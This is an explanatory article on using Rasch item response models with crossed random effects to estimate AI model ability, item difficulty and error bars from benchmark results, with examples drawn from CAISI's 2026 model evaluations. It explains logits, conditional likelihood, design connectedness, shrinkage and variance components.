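# Rasch models with crossed random effects for AI benchmarks: model ability, item difficulty and the reliability of variational error bars

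## What does a table of benchmark results contain, and how does the Rasch model read it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, for comparing AI models. An item may be an exam question, a programming problem or a simulated cyberattack. Evaluators usually report the percentage of items that a model gets right. Researchers in educational testing developed item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, to learn more from test results than the percentage of right answers. These models give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and the probability of a right answer depends on both. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960.

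Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI evaluators increasingly use item response theory (IRT) to estimate capabilities, rank systems, pick informative items and diagnose benchmark quality. They add that AI results often look unlike human exam results. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index compares models across many benchmarks. According to its *Methodology*, the index combines IRT with Bayesian modeling and gives a difficulty to each benchmark as a whole.

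The fitted abilities usually come with error bars. The reliability of these error bars depends on the data, on whether the analyst treats abilities and difficulties as draws from larger populations (random effects), and on whether the analyst uses a computational shortcut to fit the model. One such shortcut, the mean-field approximation, treats groups of unknowns as independent of one another.

### The response matrix

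Benchmark results form a table with one row per AI model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix. An entry is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or a number in between for partial credit or for a pass rate over several attempts. Some cells are empty because nobody ran that model on that item. The table's shape varies widely by benchmark. The chapter lists 48 models by 12,257 questions for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but 128 by 89 for Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. On agent benchmarks, a row usually stands for a model together with its scaffold, the program around it that supplies tools, prompts and retries, so the ability estimated from that row partly reflects the scaffold.

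In the invented example below, the items run from easy on the left to hard on the right, and a dash marks an item the model never attempted.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 75% |
| Model B | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

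Models A and B both score 75%, but A attempted the four easiest items and B the four hardest. Model C matched A's results on every item they both attempted, yet it scores 25 points lower because it also attempted items 5 and 6. An item's solve rate likewise depends on which models attempted it. One in three models solved item 5, but the rate would be 100% if only B had attempted it.

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding problems from programming contests, has a results matrix of 72 models by 1,055 problems, with 88.8% of the cells filled. Older models were tested on 713 or 880 of the problems, and newer ones on all of them. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the missing cells carry information about ability, since newer models tend to be more capable.

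### Odds, logits and the Rasch formula

To separate ability from difficulty, the Rasch model first converts the probability of success to logits. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance is 0 logits, 75% is 1.10, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60; chances below 50% have negative logits. Logits have no upper or lower limit, unlike percentages, which must stay between 0 and 100. A gain of ten percentage points multiplies the odds by 1.5 when it goes from 50% to 60%, but by about 12 when it goes from 89% to 99%.

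Write theta_i for the ability of model i and b_j for the difficulty of item j, both in logits. In the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model, the logit of success equals ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-(theta_i - b_j)))

An item's difficulty is thus the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving it.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Odds of success | P(correct) |
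|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |

An evaluator can observe this probability, at least roughly, for an AI model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that a language model with some randomness in its sampling, unlike a human test-taker, can take the same item hundreds of times without remembering earlier attempts.

Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the formula. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no probability, so the zero of the scale is a convention. The gap also gives the model its main attraction. On item j, model i has log-odds theta_i - b_j and model k has theta_k - b_j. Subtract one from the other and b_j drops out, which leaves theta_i - theta_k. In terms of odds:

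(odds of model i on item j) / (odds of model k on item j) = exp(theta_i - theta_k)

A model with a one-logit advantage over another therefore has 2.7 times the odds of answering any item correctly. The advantage in percentage points varies with the item's difficulty. If the weaker model has a 12% chance of answering correctly, the stronger one has a 27% chance. A 50% chance becomes 73%, and an 88% chance becomes 95%. If real results follow this pattern, evaluators can compare models tested on different items.

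Fitting the model means finding abilities and difficulties under which the observed table is probable. Given those values, the Rasch model treats the answers as independent of one another, so the probability of the whole table is a product with one factor per filled cell. For a model with S_i right answers, the factors in its row multiply to

exp(theta_i × S_i - sum of b_j over the items it got right) / product of (1 + exp(theta_i - b_j)) over the items it attempted.

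For a fixed list of attempted items, the estimate of theta_i depends only on S_i, the number of items the model solved, and not on which ones it solved. Stanford AIMS Lab also gives the converse, that among statistical models in which success depends on ability minus difficulty, only the logistic curve has this property. Anyone who ranks AI models by their average score and treats that average as all there is to know about ability has in effect assumed the Rasch model.

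When every model answers the same items, Rasch abilities and percentage scores must therefore rank the models in the same order. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues found identical rankings and a correlation of 0.99 between the two measures on the Civil Comments dataset.

On an incomplete table it can. The most probable ability is the one at which the expected number of right answers, summed over the attempted items, equals the actual number. Suppose the six difficulties in the small table are known to be -2, -1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 logits. Model A then gets an ability of 0.89 and model B gets 2.89, two logits higher, although both scored 75%. Model D, at 1.62, moves ahead of A. Model C gets 0.50, fairly close to A, because a model of that level would be expected to fail items 5 and 6, so those failures lower its estimate only a little. In practice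 the difficulties are also unknown and have to be estimated from the same table as the abilities.

The 2PL model extends the Rasch model by giving each item a discrimination a_j, which sets how sharply the item distinguishes strong from weak models:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-a_j × (theta_i - b_j)))

### Posterior, standard error, interval and coverage

Four answers say little about a model, and an ability estimate needs a statement of how little. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone would produce. In a Rasch model with known difficulties it is approximately

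1 / square root of (sum of P × (1 - P) over the attempted items).

For model A this comes to about 1.3 logits, which is too large to establish even the two-logit gap to model B.

An item adds most to the precision of a model's ability estimate when P is 50%, and almost nothing when success or failure is nearly certain. A hundred items that match the model's ability give a standard error of 0.20 logits, compared with 0.31 if they are all two logits too easy. The same test can therefore measure a middling model well but a very strong one badly. For this reason, Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, which covers the organisation's tests in American schools, gives the standard error as a function of the student's level.

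Bayesian methods express uncertainty as a posterior, the probability distribution of the unknown quantities given the data and the statistical model. The calculation starts from a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the results are seen, and weights each value by how probable it makes those results. If a model solves 3 of 4 items, all of difficulty 0, and we assume beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior for its ability peaks near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the model solves 30 of 40 such items, also 75%, the peak moves to about 0.97 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.33. With more data at the same success rate, the starting assumption matters less and the peak approaches 1.10, the logit of 75%.

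The standard deviation of the posterior serves as a standard error. When the posterior is roughly bell-shaped, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Over many uses, 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. The share that do is called their coverage. Researchers can check coverage by simulation. They choose the true abilities, generate tables of results from them, fit the model to each table and count how many intervals contain the true value. Coverage falls below 95% when the standard errors are too small. If the reported standard error is half the correct one, for example, the "95%" interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

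### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Governments now publish results in this form. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

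CAISI (2026) fitted a 1PL model because it is simple and predicts well. The main figure covers 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI controlled scaffolds and token budgets to make the rows comparable, and gave equal weight to each of five domains, from mathematics to hacking, and to each benchmark within a domain. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the 285 hacking challenges in one benchmark, so CAISI used the fitted model to infer its 32% score from those.

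CAISI converts abilities to a points scale, on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. Since the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, one point is about 0.0055 logits. An interval of ±28 points is therefore ±0.15 logits, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.08 logits.

| Model | CAISI score, with 95% interval | Standard error in logits | Odds of success relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro |
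|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 0.08 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) uses 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds. This is nearly the same scale, so the standard error is still about 0.08.

The gap of 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is much larger than these intervals. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance under the fitted model. DeepSeek V4 Pro is only 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI treated these two models as similar in capability and used GPT-5.4 mini as the reference for its cost comparison. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is plus or minus 54 points, which only just includes zero. With slightly narrower error bars,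 the interval would have excluded zero and the conclusion would have been that DeepSeek V4 Pro is better. The 54 is approximate, because two models that answered the same items may well have related errors.

So it matters what the error bars include, especially whether they allow for the choice of items, because that choice changed how V4 Pro compared with other models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's suite, which the centre had committed to in advance and which included non-public benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Under the Rasch model, a harder set of items cannot produce such a shift, since difficulty cancels when one compares two models, so something about the particular items favoured some models over others.

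CAISI does not say how it computed the intervals or whether they account for the choice of items. The July report repeats the 1PL formula and explains the shaded band around its trend lines, but gives no method for the error bars on the abilities.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, rerunning it on the same items reproduces its score exactly, so its accuracy on the benchmark has no uncertainty. A fresh set of items would still give a different score, so intervals for accuracy across the wider universe have to be wider. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider universe.

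You can't tell from the width of a published interval which quantity it describes. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and gave its hacking ability a wider interval than those of other models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the extra width to the evidence, a single benchmark of 41 tasks. But chance variation in both the answers and the choice of tasks grows as the number of tasks falls, so an interval that ignored the choice of tasks would also have widened.

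## When can the Rasch model separate ability from difficulty?

The small example above took the six difficulties as known. With a real response matrix, the evaluator knows neither the difficulties nor the abilities, and needs each to estimate the other.

In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961), Georg Rasch required that a comparison of two test questions should not depend on which people answered them or on what other questions the test might contain. Likewise, a comparison of two people should not depend on which questions they answered or on who else took the test. He later called this property "specific objectivity". For an AI benchmark, it means that the estimated gap between two models should be the same, apart from chance, whichever of the benchmark's items the evaluator uses.

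In Rasch's *On Specific Objectivity* (1977), "specific" means that objectivity is limited to a stated frame of reference, which consists of particular test-takers, particular tasks and a particular kind of response. On agent benchmarks, the test-taker is a model with its scaffold, and ability and difficulty may be separable for one collection of models and items but not for another.

### How ability cancels

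Take two items and a model of ability theta. The model can solve exactly one of them in two ways:

P(only item 1 right) = exp(theta - b_1) / D

P(only item 2 right) = exp(theta - b_2) / D

Here D stands for (1 + exp(theta - b_1)) × (1 + exp(theta - b_2)) in both lines. Now restrict attention to the cases with exactly one right answer. To get the probability that it was item 1, divide the top line by the sum of the two. D cancels, and so does the factor exp(theta):

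P(item 1 right, given exactly one right) = exp(-b_1) / (exp(-b_1) + exp(-b_2))

Ability has gone. With b_1 = 0 and b_2 = 1, the result is 0.73 for every model, weak or strong.

| Ability | Only item 1 right | Only item 2 right | Share with item 1 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 73% |
| 0 | 36.6% | 13.4% | 73% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 8.7% | 73% |

An analyst can therefore estimate the difference in difficulty by counting. If 44 models solve only item 1 and 16 solve only item 2, the estimate of b_2 - b_1 is the logarithm of 44/16, or 1.01 logits. These 60 models may be any mixture of weak and strong. Rasch's *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (1966) uses this result to check the Rasch model. The analyst splits the test-takers into groups by any principle, repeats the count in each group, and sees whether the ratios agree within chance.

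Rasch did not at first see how unusual the cancellation was. In 1959 he explained a related model of reading speed to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who listened politely until the reader's parameter dropped out of the formula, and then kept returning to that step. According to *On Specific Objectivity*, Frisch's reaction led Rasch to ask which class of models has this property.

The same algebra compares two models. Item difficulty cancels if we count only the items that exactly one of them solved. If models A and B both attempt 500 items, and A alone solves 60 while B alone solves 30, the estimated ability gap is the natural logarithm of 60/30, or 0.69 logits, with a standard error of about 0.22 (the square root of 1/60 + 1/30). The other 410 items, which both models solved or both failed, do not enter the calculation. Rasch thought this comparison impractical because a psychological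 test has few items and many test-takers. AI benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench usually have many items and few models, which makes the comparison practical.

### From two items to the whole response matrix

With more items, the number of right answers takes over the role that "exactly one right" had for two. Fix a model's total at r. The probability of any particular set of r solved items is then

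exp(-(sum of b_j over the items solved)) / gamma_r

where gamma_r is the sum of the same expression over every possible set of r items. Take three items with difficulties 0, 1 and 2, and a model that solved two of them. The chance that it solved the two easiest is 67%. It solved the easiest and the hardest with a chance of 24%, and the two hardest with a chance of 9%. These figures hold at every ability.

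The ability estimate therefore depends only on the total, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic for ability. The pattern of right and wrong answers carries information about difficulty, so the difficulties can be estimated separately. The product of the formula above over all models is the conditional likelihood, which depends only on the difficulties. The analyst picks the difficulties that maximise it, then uses them to estimate the abilities. A model that solved everything or nothing does not affect the difficulty estimates, because only one pattern gives that total.

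The more obvious method is to fit all abilities and difficulties at once by maximum likelihood, but its estimates are wrong when there are few models or few items. With only two items, a model that solved one of them gets a fitted ability midway between the two difficulties. If d is the fitted gap in difficulty, the fitted chance that such a model solved item 1 is 1/(1 + exp(-d/2)). Matching the 73% in the example requires d = 2, twice the true value, and testing more models does not help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix*, point out that joint estimation is inconsistent when the number of items is fixed, and prove that the error disappears as the numbers of models and items both grow.

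AI benchmarks usually have fewer models than items, in which case joint estimation exaggerates the ability gaps between models. With two models, it doubles the gap. The usual rule of thumb is that it multiplies the gaps by I/(I - 1) for I models. For the 35 models in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that inflates the gaps by about 3%, which is small next to the other uncertainties, but for five models the inflation would be about 25%.

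When the matrix is complete, abilities and percentages give the same ranking, so an evaluator who only wants a ranking can use percentages.

### When models attempt different items

The Rasch model helps when the matrix has missing responses. Suppose a benchmark's items have only two difficulty levels, easy and hard, and a weaker AI model attempts mostly easy items while a stronger one attempts mostly hard items.

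| | Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Raw score | Expected score on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 of 80 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 65% | 50% |
| Stronger model | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58% | 70% |

The stronger model's odds of success are 9 on easy items and 1 on hard ones, against 3 and 1/3 for the weaker model. Its odds are three times as high on both kinds of item, an advantage of 1.10 logits. The Rasch model recovers exactly this advantage, even though the weaker model leads by seven points on raw score. In this example, the two columns already show the advantage because the items are sorted by difficulty. Items on a real benchmark are not sorted beforehand, so the Rasch model has to estimate their difficulties.

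*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) compares average scores with a 2PL model in simulations where the true ranking is known. One simulation had eight invented security products and six types of attack, with a third of the pairings missing and the weaker products tested mainly on easy attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, and the second-best product came fifth because it had faced mostly sophisticated attacks. The 2PL model recovered the true order completely. Across 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty range, its average rank correlation was never below 0.993. When no results were missing, average scores did just as well as the 2PL model. But Kang also generated the results from a 2PL model, so the fitted model was bound to have the right form. The simulations therefore show how badly averages can fail,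 but they give much less evidence of how well item response models would do on real results.

The correction cannot handle data that are missing because someone selected results by outcome. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 items of difficulty 0, and its developer withholds 20 of the failures. The remaining results, 50 out of 80, give an ability estimate of 0.51 logits when the correct figure is 0. An evaluator may still choose items by difficulty, topic or date without causing this bias, because the chance of a right answer on a given item does not depend on whether anyone ran it.

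### What the results cannot determine

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so the analyst has to choose where zero is. Rasch proposed a standard item as the reference point. Chen and colleagues make the abilities sum to zero. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sets the first test-taker's ability to zero for part of its analysis. Differences in ability between models are the same under all of these conventions, but calling one model "twice as able" as another has no meaning under any of them.

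The choice of zero point does affect the error bars on individual abilities. Suppose there are many models and each ability has a standard error of 0.20 when the abilities sum to zero. If the analyst instead fixes model 1 at zero, its standard error is zero and every other model's rises to about 0.28, because each ability is then measured as a distance from model 1 and includes the uncertainty about both models. The standard error of the difference between any two models is 0.28 either way. A reader comparing the error bars of two leaderboards should therefore first check how each one sets its zero.

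The problem is worse when the table splits into separate blocks. Suppose models A and B attempted items 1 to 50, and models C and D attempted items 51 to 100. Adding 3 logits to the abilities of C and D and to the difficulties of items 51 to 100 leaves every probability in the filled cells unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether C is far better or far worse than A, however many more attempts are made within the blocks. Chen and colleagues prove that comparison across the whole table requires a connected design, in which a chain of shared items, possibly a long one, links any two models. They also prove that a connected design is enough to determine every difference among abilities and difficulties once the success probabilities in the filled cells are known. They apply the model to votes in the US Senate and compare Marco Rubio with Judd Gregg, who never served at the same time,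 through colleagues whose terms overlapped with both.

A Bayesian analysis returns an answer even for a disconnected table, and that answer can be misleading. In the example, each block has 2 models and 50 items. If the prior gives every ability and difficulty a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the assumption that a block's 52 values scatter around zero fixes the block's position with a standard deviation of at most about 0.14 logits, once the results have determined the differences within the block. The gap between the blocks then has a standard deviation of about 0.20. This precision depends entirely on the assumption that the two sets of items, and the two pairs of models, came from the same populations. If someone wrote items 51 to 100 to be harder, the estimated gap will be wrong by roughly the extra difficulty, and the interval around it will still be narrow.

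Connection is also a matter of degree. Suppose two large blocks share only one item, which 16 models in each block attempted, each with a 50% chance of solving it. Even if we know every ability gap within each block, the standard error of the item's difficulty is 0.5 in each block, so the standard error of the gap between the blocks is 0.7. With 25 such items, it would fall to 0.14. If every model in one block solved the only shared item and every model in the other failed it, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap would be infinite. The ability estimate for a model that solved every item it attempted is also infinite, unless a prior keeps it finite.

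A table can be connected with few filled cells if those cells are chosen at random. Peng and colleagues show that the critical share of filled cells is on the order of log(r)/r for r test-takers and a similar number of items. For a thousand of each, that is about 0.7% of the cells, or seven items per model. Below this share the table is almost certainly disconnected, and at a sufficiently large multiple of it the estimates converge on the true values. But evaluators rarely leave cells empty at random. They skip whole benchmarks or stop running old models, and then a table with half its cells filled can still be disconnected.

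Non-random gaps are harmless when the blocks overlap. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 test-takers and 200 items, splitting the test-takers into five groups and giving each group a different half of the items. The typical error in ability was 0.25 logits, the same as when half of the cells were filled at random, and the 95% intervals covered the true values close to 95% of the time. That coverage is again a best case, because they fitted the Rasch model to results generated by the same model.

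### Why the 2PL model loses the cancellation

In the 2PL model each item has its own discrimination a_j. Repeat the two-item calculation with it, and the probability that item 1 was the one solved becomes

1 / (1 + exp(a_2 × (theta - b_2) - a_1 × (theta - b_1)))

Ability drops out of the comparison between two items only if their discriminations, a_1 and a_2, are equal. Let item 1 have discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, and item 2 discrimination 2 and difficulty 1. Among models that solved exactly one of the two, the share that solved item 1 is 88% at ability 0, 50% at ability 2 and 12% at ability 4. An analyst who counted these models would correctly find item 1 easier in a sample of weak models and item 2 easier in a sample of strong ones, because the two success curves cross at ability 2.

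Unequal discriminations affect comparisons of models less. A model with higher ability still has better odds on every item, as long as all discriminations are positive, but the size of its advantage now depends on the item. A one-unit gap in ability multiplies the odds by 2.7 on item 1 and by 7.4 on item 2. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this as the loss of a common unit. The number of solved items is also no longer a sufficient statistic for ability. The sufficient statistic is now a total that weights each solved item by its discrimination, which must be estimated from the data.

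*Invariance of comparisons* (Tutz, 2024) argues that ability can be separated from difficulty in any model where the probability of success is a fixed rising curve applied to ability minus difficulty, whether or not the curve is logistic. Applying the inverse of the curve to a person's success probabilities on two items and subtracting the results cancels ability. This requires all items to share one curve, a condition the 2PL model drops by allowing each item its own slope. Only the logistic curve makes the total score sufficient for ability, which allows estimation by conditional likelihood. Tutz constructs a different estimator, based on pairs of items, that also works for other curves. In a simulation with 100 people and six items that followed the Rasch model, its average error was 0.27 logits, against 0.23 for conditional likelihood.

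### A requirement of measurement, or one model among several?

Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes two schools of thought on what to do when items differ in discrimination. The prescriptive school keeps the Rasch model and removes the items that do not fit it, while the descriptive school keeps the items and looks for a model that fits them.

The prescriptive case for the Rasch model is that a measurement should not depend on the particular sample. *Objectivity*, a note from the Rasch school, calls this independence a cornerstone of all measurement, and *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* derives the model's formula from it. On this view, poor fit is evidence against the items. In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch parodied the alternative as comparing the volumes of a glass and a bottle and getting an answer that depends on the heights of some books on a shelf. AI evaluation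 has a similar problem when the gap between two models changes because a third joins the leaderboard or a developer picks a different set of benchmarks.

The descriptive school replies that real items do differ, and that removing those that fit badly discards information about which items discriminate best. Removing them may also leave a benchmark that measures something narrower than its designers intended, for example if the tasks that fit badly in a hacking benchmark are the long, multi-step ones. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that an analyst who drops enough items can almost always get the rest to fit the model, even if the results are noise.

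*Ordering individuals with sum scores* shows that models less restrictive than the Rasch model can rank people differently than their number of right answers does, and proposes a weaker condition under which that number still ranks them fairly. This condition would be enough for a leaderboard that only ranks AI models, but not for one that also reports how far apart their abilities are.

The prescriptive school is right that anyone who compares AI models across different items needs separation, which a 2PL fit does not fully provide. Choosing the Rasch model does not guarantee separation either. If the items discriminate unequally, the fitted abilities will depend on which items each AI model attempted, so the fit needs checking on each benchmark. CAISI gives descriptive reasons for using the Rasch model, namely that it is simple and predicts well.

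Jo and Wilson (2026) also object, in *Position*, that evaluators who switch from accuracy to an item response ability have adopted a different theory of capability, often without saying so. Accuracy belongs to classical test theory, in which, as Stemler and Naples put it, 70 right answers out of 100 mean the same thing for everyone. Ability is a hidden trait that exists only within a particular statistical model. Jo and Wilson point out that two AI models with equal accuracy can receive different abilities if they miss items with different discrimination. In the two-item example, a model that solved only item 2 would get a higher ability than one that solved only item 1.

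That example needs unequal discriminations, so it cannot arise under the Rasch model when every model attempts every item. The distinction between accuracy and ability still matters under the Rasch model, because accuracy depends on the mix of items. The stronger model in the table above scores 58% on the items it attempted and would score 70% on an even mix, with the same ability. However, accuracy on a given mix remains well defined for a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at coding, whereas a single ability would misdescribe it on both. Jo and Wilson do not claim that either theory is better, and ask evaluators to state which one they are using. Accuracy on a known mix of tasks is the safer figure for predicting success on that mix. Ability is worth its extra assumptions when the models have attempted different items.

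## Why treat both models and items as random samples?

A benchmark contains only some of the items it could have included. With other items, every AI model would have scored a little differently. This matters to anyone who takes the score as a measure of programming ability, but not to someone who only wants to know how many of LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems a model solves.

Statisticians account for the choice of items by treating difficulty as a random effect. A random effect is an unknown quantity that the analyst treats as a draw from a population, and the analyst estimates that population's variance along with the model's other unknowns. A fixed effect is an unknown quantity that the analyst estimates on its own, without assuming it was drawn from a population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) informally defines an effect as fixed if the particular choice does not limit how general a claim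 one can make.

### From nouns and verbs to test items

The problem first came up in the psychology of language, in a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and *Can We Count on LLMs?* retells. Two experimenters test whether nouns or verbs score higher on some language task. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. The first finds that nouns score significantly higher, while the second, using different words, finds that verbs do. Both allowed for the random choice of people but not of words, so each result holds only for the words in that experiment.

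Herbert Clark named this mistake "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) recount in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* that Clark's remedy was to analyse the results once by participant and once by item, then combine the two into a single, stricter test. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, either analysis alone could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

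Treating items as a random sample can increase a standard error. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, analysed the answers of 316 psychology students to 24 questions about frustrating situations, such as a bus that fails to stop. Half the questions asked whether the student would want to curse, scold or shout, and half asked whether the student would actually do it. An analysis that assumed the type of question fully determined its "difficulty" put the gap between wanting and doing at 0.68 logits, with a standard error of 0.06. When De Boeck let questions of the same type differ at random, the gap was 0.71 and the standard error 0.15. The standard error grew because the second analysis accounted for the small sample of 12 questions of each type.

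Item response theory had usually treated test-takers as random and items as fixed. Van den Noortgate, De Boeck and Meulders (2003) made both random in *Cross-Classification Multilevel Logistic Models in Psychometrics*, and De Boeck later set out the four possible combinations. For AI benchmarks they are:

| | Items fixed | Items random |
|---|---|---|
| **Models fixed** | These models on these items | These models on any items of this kind |
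| **Models random** | These items for any models of this kind | Any models and any items of these kinds |

De Boeck thought the choice between fixed and random effects should depend on the purpose, and preferred fixed test-takers and random items for measuring individuals. By that argument, an evaluator who wants to measure GPT-5.5 should treat its ability as fixed, since the model wasn't sampled at random.

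But De Boeck gives uncertainty as a second reason for using random effects. Before seeing the results, the evaluator knows roughly what range of abilities to expect. A prior distribution with an unknown variance expresses this, and it has the same mathematical form as the distribution of a population. This helps most for models with few results, including those that solved every task and would otherwise have an infinite ability estimate.

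### The model with crossed random effects

With both effects random, the Rasch model becomes

logit P(correct) = mu + theta_i - b_j

theta_i ~ N(0, t2_theta)

b_j ~ N(0, t2_b)

Here N(0, v) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Abilities and difficulties both have population mean zero, so mu is the logit of success for an average model on an average item. The statistical model has three parameters, mu and the two variances, however large the response matrix is. The analyst infers each ability and difficulty from these parameters and the results.

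The random effects are crossed because each model answers many items and each item is given to many models. Effects are nested when each level of one factor belongs to only one level of another, as a chemistry question belongs only to chemistry. AI evaluations often have both. Models are crossed with items, items are nested within subjects, and repeated attempts are nested within each model-item pair.

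Crossed data can't be split into separate groups and analysed one at a time, as nested data can, because results in the same row share an ability and results in the same column share a difficulty. This is why De Boeck described the doubly random model as a challenge for estimation, although four methods gave very similar estimates from the questionnaire data.

### Shrinkage

Treating abilities as draws from a population pulls each estimate towards the population mean. This is called shrinkage, and its strength depends on how much the model's own results reveal. If a model's own results have standard error se, its estimated distance from the mean is multiplied by

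t2_theta / (t2_theta + se^2)

Suppose abilities have a variance of 1, and a model's own results put it 2 logits above the mean.

| Standard error from own results | Multiplier | Estimate after shrinkage | Standard error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (about 4 items) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 (about 16 items) | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 (about 100 items) | 0.96 | 1.92 | 0.20 |

Shrinkage cuts the estimate by more than half when there are only four items, because most of the apparent lead could be luck, but it hardly changes the estimate when there are a hundred.

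The population variance is estimated from the same data. If the unshrunk estimates have a variance of 1.25 across models, and errors account for 0.25 of it, the remaining 1.0 is the variance of ability. This estimate is uncertain when there are few models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks on which language models act as judges, where there are tens of thousands of results to estimate the error variance but only a handful of systems to estimate the variance between them. Even if abilities were measured perfectly, the standard error of the variance between models would be about 31% of its value with 22 models and 71% with five.

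Shrinkage improves the estimates on average over the population, but not for every model. When a new model is far ahead of the others, shrinkage pulls its estimate back towards theirs, and evaluators often care most about such models. The effect is slight on a benchmark with hundreds of well-matched items, but it can hide much of a real advance on an expensive agent benchmark with a dozen tasks.

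Random effects are also useful when there are too many combinations to estimate separately. *DEPART* (2026) compares 7 language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, and allows each model to be unusually good or bad in particular languages and on particular benchmarks. There are hundreds of these model-language and model-benchmark pairings, many with little data. Fitting a fixed effect for each would overfit, whereas random effects shrink the poorly measured estimates towards zero.

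### Which errors cancel between two models?

The variances of ability, difficulty and noise are called variance components. In De Boeck's questionnaire, the variance was 1.887 between people (31% of the total), 1.280 between questions (21%) and 2.892 for noise (48%).

These components determine the error bars. The calculation is simplest when results are continuous scores with normal noise of variance s2 and every model attempts all J items. The average score of model i is then

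mu + theta_i - (average of the b_j) + (average of the noise)

The model's true level is mu + theta_i. The average difficulty of the J items has variance t2_b/J around the population mean of zero, and the average noise has variance s2/J, so

error variance of a model's level = t2_b/J + s2/J

The first term is the item-sampling variance, which arises because the benchmark's items may be easier or harder than average for their kind. It falls only as the number of items grows, so testing more models does not reduce it.

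When two models answer the same items, the average difficulty is the same number in both rows. Subtract one row from the other and it disappears:

error variance of the difference between two models = 2 × s2/J

With the questionnaire's variance components and J = 24, the item-sampling variance is 0.053 and the noise variance is 0.121. A person's level has a standard error of 0.42, or 0.35 if the analyst treats the questions as fixed. The difference between two people has a standard error of 0.49. Combining the two standard errors of 0.42 as if they were independent would give 0.59, because it counts the variance from question difficulty twice, although that variance cancels in the difference.

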